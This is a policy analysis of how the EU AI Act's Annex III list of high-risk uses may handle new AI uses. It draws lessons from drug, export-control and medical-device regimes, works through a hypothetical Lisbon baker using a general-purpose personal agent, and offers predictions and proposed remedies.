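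Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that lists decisions instead of AI systems. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. This wording covers tenant screening and motor insurance, which Annex III does not clearly include. The classification also depends on what a system does in practice, so a provider has less to gain from stating a narrow purpose. But the law exempts narrow procedural tasks, much as Article 6(3) does, and people can disagree about when a factor is "substantial". The duties were to start on 1 February 2026. Companies objected to the cost, and the governor, who had signed the law with reservations, asked legislators to revise it. They could not agree on a new text at a special session in August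 2025, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026 to allow another attempt.

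## Which findings carry over to AI use lists

Nobody has enforced the EU's high-risk duties yet, so any forecast of how well its AI list will work for new uses has to draw on the older regimes. Medical device law is the closest match because it also classifies a product by the purpose its maker states. Drug and chip controls are useful comparisons for some questions but misleading for others.

### How uses differ from molecules and chips

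Most of the redesigns in the older regimes changed a property that the entry measured but buyers cared little about. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips, and hemp companies switched to a compound with one double bond in a different place. An Annex III entry, by contrast, usually describes what the customer is paying for. A company can't remove applicant ranking from a product and still sell it to employers who want job applicants ranked, so this kind of circumvention carries over poorly to AI use lists.

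Companies can still restructure a product so that an entry no longer covers it, much as British employers avoided a payroll charge by paying staff in wine. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat software that prices health insurance as high-risk, but not software that decides how much to pay on a claim. They also treat software that scores a mortgage applicant as high-risk, but not software that scores a business owner backing a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A lender could therefore avoid the entry by lending to its customers' companies instead of to the customers.

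Avoiding an entry is also cheaper when a provider can rewrite its documents instead of changing its product. The main cost is lost sales, because the provider has to stop promoting the listed use in its advertising as well as its instructions. Suppose a software company earns €2 million a year from employers, and complying would cost €300,000 but rewriting its documents only €20,000. Ignoring the risk of a fine, rewriting is cheaper if the company then loses less than €280,000 in sales, or 14 per cent. A specialised recruitment product would probably lose far more, because employers look for software marketed for recruitment. A general-purpose assistant might lose almost nothing, since its customers already know that it can read a CV.

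Unlisted AI uses are harder to detect than unlisted drugs. A chemist who finds an unfamiliar molecule in a blood sample can identify it without knowing who sold it. An outsider has no similar test for whether a program ranked a rejected job applicant near the bottom, and the applicant rarely finds out. The best evidence is in usage logs, which the provider or the employer holds. With these logs, an authority could detect a new use within days, much faster than laboratories find a new drug, but no authority routinely sees them.

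The Commission can add uses to the list within the eight areas, as the DEA can add drugs, but a new area needs legislation, as the new hemp definition did. The Commission also needs evidence of risk before it can act. Most of the delay in listing drugs came before the formal procedure began, and the same will probably be true of AI uses.

AI supply has a bottleneck, but it is hard to control. Many products run on general-purpose models from a few companies, and the act already puts duties on those companies. But a model that ranks applicants can also translate menus, so its provider can't simply withdraw it to stop one use. Developers can also download other capable models and run them themselves. The closest older parallel is CBD, which also has too many lawful uses to ban.

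In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by a technology industry association, Ebers (2024) objects that a separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with regulating by risk. The objection is fair for hiring, where the risk depends on how the employer uses the model. It is weaker for dangers that come from a model's abilities, such as finding security flaws.

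Lag may do less harm with AI, because other laws already apply to unlisted uses. An employer who uses unlisted software must still obey equality and data protection law, and EU courts have applied equality law even before a formal recruitment procedure begins. But these laws mostly help people who know that a machine treated them unfairly, and they rarely require anyone to test a product before selling it. For systems outside the high-risk class, the AI Act mainly encourages voluntary codes of conduct, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

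### Known companies and criminals

Drug dealers may be a poor guide to how AI providers will behave after a listing. AI providers are mostly known companies with offices, shareholders and reputations, so they are easy to find, while a dealer can disappear. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Britain's ban moved much of the trade in new drugs from shops to street dealers, but there is little reason to expect a similar shift in recruitment software.

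It matters much less for circumvention, because many who redesigned products were not breaking the law. Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, and a federal appeals court accepted that delta-8 products were legal hemp. If anything, a lawful company has more reason to redesign than a criminal does, because it has more to lose from breaking the law.

Some lawful industries are better guides to AI than others. Chip controls involved one dominant seller, Nvidia, and published specifications, so officials could see what the company had changed and respond within about a year. AI providers publish no comparable figure for how strongly a system influences a decision. The market for AI applications has many small sellers, as the hemp trade did, because a new company can build a product on somebody else's model at little cost.

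Device makers resemble AI providers most closely, since they state a purpose, classify their own products and argue about the classification. Hospitals impose some discipline on device makers, and banks and large employers may do the same to AI providers by insisting on software that meets the high-risk requirements. A shopkeeper who subscribes to a general assistant probably won't ask whether it meets them.

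Known companies can also try to change or delay a rule, something drug dealers can rarely do. Dozens of European companies publicly asked for a pause in the EU's AI duties in 2025, although the EU said it postponed them mainly because technical standards were late. The drug evidence therefore probably understates how often entries on AI use lists will change before anyone enforces them.

### A month with a personal agent

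A list of purposes works worst for general-purpose agents, because the customer chooses the purpose after buying the product. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "built to handle everything". Each one has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their release in the European Economic Area on 2 December 2026, exactly a year before the Annex III duties begin.

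Suppose Ana, who owns a bakery in Lisbon, subscribes and is still using the agent in January 2028. A product like this probably changes too often to keep the exemption for systems already on sale, so assume the exemption no longer applies.

In the first week, 80 people apply for a job at the counter, and Ana asks the agent to read the applications in her mailbox and pick the best five. This is a listed use. Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that produces a "top 5" list is high-risk even if the recruiter can override it. The exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply, because ranking people by how well they would do a job is profiling. Asking for summaries on Monday and a ranking on Wednesday wouldn't change this, because an agent's linked steps are assessed together under the draft.

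It is less clear who owes the duties. The act distinguishes the provider, who puts a system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft counts those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. That would make OpenAI the provider of a high-risk system unless its materials consistently ruled out hiring.

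Hiring is a foreseeable use. An earlier OpenAI agent could draw up lists of job candidates, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025). Ruling out hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the product's advertising suggested otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing.

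*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on agent safety testing, considers almost the same case and also places the duties on the agent's provider. It relies on the principle that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. But the Commission's draft applies that principle to people who oversee a system's output, not to customers who give it a new task, so the principle only partly supports the conclusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled whether a provider's stated purpose is enough to keep an agent off the list, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it.

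If OpenAI did exclude hiring clearly and everywhere, the duties might pass to Ana. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Ana would then have to document and test a system whose workings she cannot inspect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the original provider would still have to assess foreseeable misuse. But the provision the paper cites applies only to high-risk systems, so a company that had kept its agent off the list might escape that duty too.

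A single typed request might not change a system's purpose. In that case, the high-risk system that ranked the 80 applicants would have no provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

In the second week Ana asks the agent to compare insurance for her delivery van and private health cover for herself. Annex III does not include motor insurance. The health entry covers systems that assess a person's risk or set the premium, so it applies to the insurer's pricing software and its provider. Ana's agent only compares the offers, so it probably falls outside the entry, just as the draft leaves out tools that help people complete a loan application. But if she can buy the policy through the agent, EU insurance law might treat the agent's provider as a distributor, as it does some comparison websites.

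In the third week the agent books a holiday in the Alps. Travel arrangements are among the tasks OpenAI promised at the launch, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and travel is not one of the eight areas. But the agent also ranks five self-employed mountain guides for Ana. The draft treats a platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers as a recruitment system, because the ranking affects their access to work. By that reasoning, this part of the holiday booking is a listed use. The act does not count private users as deployers, so Ana has no duties here and only the provider could have any.

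The act classifies the product, but the risk depends on the request. If its use in hiring makes the agent high-risk, it is also high-risk for customers who only book flights. The provider could avoid this by selling a separate version for hiring and making the standard one refuse to rank people. OpenAI already runs a separate check before dots act, and a similar check could enforce the refusal. This would change the product as well as its label, but Ana could still try to get around the refusal by asking which of the 80 letters sounds most enthusiastic.

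### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements, since nobody has a formula for turning episodes about drugs and chips into odds for software.

| Prediction | Older episode | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers that leave an entry mostly change their descriptions and terms before they disable any function | "Not for human consumption" labels on Spice | 80% | By the end of 2029, most such products technically block the listed use |
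| By the end of 2029, the Commission adds at most two uses to Annex III and no new area takes effect | The EU's addition of only one test to its high-risk diagnostic lists in 23 years | 85% | Three new uses, or one new area |
| Up to the end of 2030, most published disputes about classification concern exemptions or a system's influence on decisions | The German case about a dermatology app's class | 65% | Most concern something else, such as who counts as the provider |
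| Employers move some screening from recruitment software to general-purpose agents | The switch from JWH-018 to JWH-073 after Germany's ban | 60% | Use of agents for screening grows no faster in the EU than in Britain |
| Some providers hold back improvements to keep the exemption for systems already on sale | The extra time for older diagnostic tests, which ends if the design changes | 50% | Nearly all hiring and credit systems on sale in 2029 meet the duties in full |

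Slow listing gets the highest figure because it does not depend on anyone trying to avoid the law. The main risk to that prediction is a scandal during negotiations on another AI bill. Lawmakers could then add a new area to that bill, as they added the ban on fake intimate images to the last one.

Relabelling should be the easiest to check. Researchers could save the product pages and terms of several hundred hiring, credit and insurance tools before December 2027, compare them with later versions, and test whether the software still performs the listed task. A changed description would not be enough evidence of relabelling on its own, because the company may have stopped selling the function.

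Employers everywhere are likely to use agents more, so the shift to agents needs to be compared with the shift in a place outside Annex III. Britain is a reasonable choice, since dots became available there on the same day and Annex III does not apply to purely British hiring. If authorities follow the Commission's draft and treat agents as high-risk, switching to them no longer has a legal advantage, which could make this prediction fail.

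The prediction about held-back improvements is the weakest, because the diagnostic rules are evidence that manufacturers have an incentive to hold back improvements, but not of how many have done so. Software companies also lose customers quickly if they stop improving their products.

### Remedies from the older regimes

Temporary listing would let the Commission act before it had the evidence for a permanent entry. In American drug control it produced fast bans, but a permanent decision on the fentanyl relatives then took more than seven years. AI providers need time to write technical documentation and set up quality management, so a one-year listing might expire about when they were ready to comply. A lighter version that only required providers to register the new use and report serious incidents for a year seems more useful. Britain similarly limited its temporary drug orders by not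 punishing possession. EU lawmakers would have to create this power, because the act does not include it.

Wider entries would close some gaps at once. For example, the Commission could extend the insurance entry to motor and home policies if it found the risk high enough. But wider entries can also cover too much, which made research harder under the drug class bans and has already led the EU to narrow the term "safety component". Widening Annex III should not create the long queue for reviewers that followed the new diagnostic rules, because providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves in every area except biometrics. In those areas, though, nobody independent checks the result before the product goes on sale.

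The Commission's draft on general-purpose systems is in effect a very wide list entry. If courts accept it, an agent that mostly books flights could be subject to the same duties as recruitment software. Providers might respond by blocking hiring tasks. That would protect applicants from untested rankings, but small employers like Ana would lose a cheap tool.

Catch-all clauses have support in the AI literature. Cabral wants providers to assess each system's risk, so that unlisted systems could count as high-risk too. Ebers also complains that the act does not classify risk case by case, weigh benefits against risks, or rely enough on empirical evidence, but thinks existing tools, such as guidelines and amendments by the Commission, can fix this. Experience with the American analogue clause is a reason for caution about a broad test, because one jury convicted and another acquitted in cases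 involving similar products. Providers judging their own systems would probably disagree at least as much.

Export controls offer a narrower model that suits agents better, because they can cover an ordinary item based on what the buyer will do with it. An authority could tell a named provider that a particular use of its system now counts as high-risk, or the duties could begin once the provider knows that many customers use it that way. The American letters to chip companies are a fast form of the first option, but officials do not publish them, so an AI version would need publication and a right of appeal. A rule based on what providers know would encourage them either to watch their customers closely or to avoid finding out what they do.

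Treating every new use as high-risk by default would protect people most, but it is the approach least suited to AI because users of a general agent find new uses every day, and no authority could classify them all. A device maker, by comparison, launches a new type of product every few years. Providers would also present new uses as variations on old ones, as American device makers do when they claim equivalence. New Zealand's approval scheme for drugs failed partly because companies had no workable way to prove low risk, and the standards for AI are late too. The default might still work for new uses by police and border authorities, where there are few buyers and mistakes can be hard to undo.

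Monitoring unlisted uses costs the least and would help target the other remedies. Europe's early warning system for drugs works because laboratories send their results to one agency. The European Commission plans to collect practical cases from AI providers, users and national authorities, partly through a help desk and supervised test programmes. This plan will mainly reach companies that come forward.

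Large agent providers could add what is missing by publishing, twice a year, how many EU customers used their agents to judge applicants, tenants or borrowers. They would have to analyse private conversations to produce these counts. They might also undercount uses that could bring them new duties, so an auditor would need to check a sample.

Monitoring also achieves little if nobody has to respond. The UN did not review JWH-018 until five and a half years after chemists had identified it. The EU could require the Commission to decide within six months whether to list any use that affects more than a set number of people. However, providers would have a reason to keep their reported figures just below that number.
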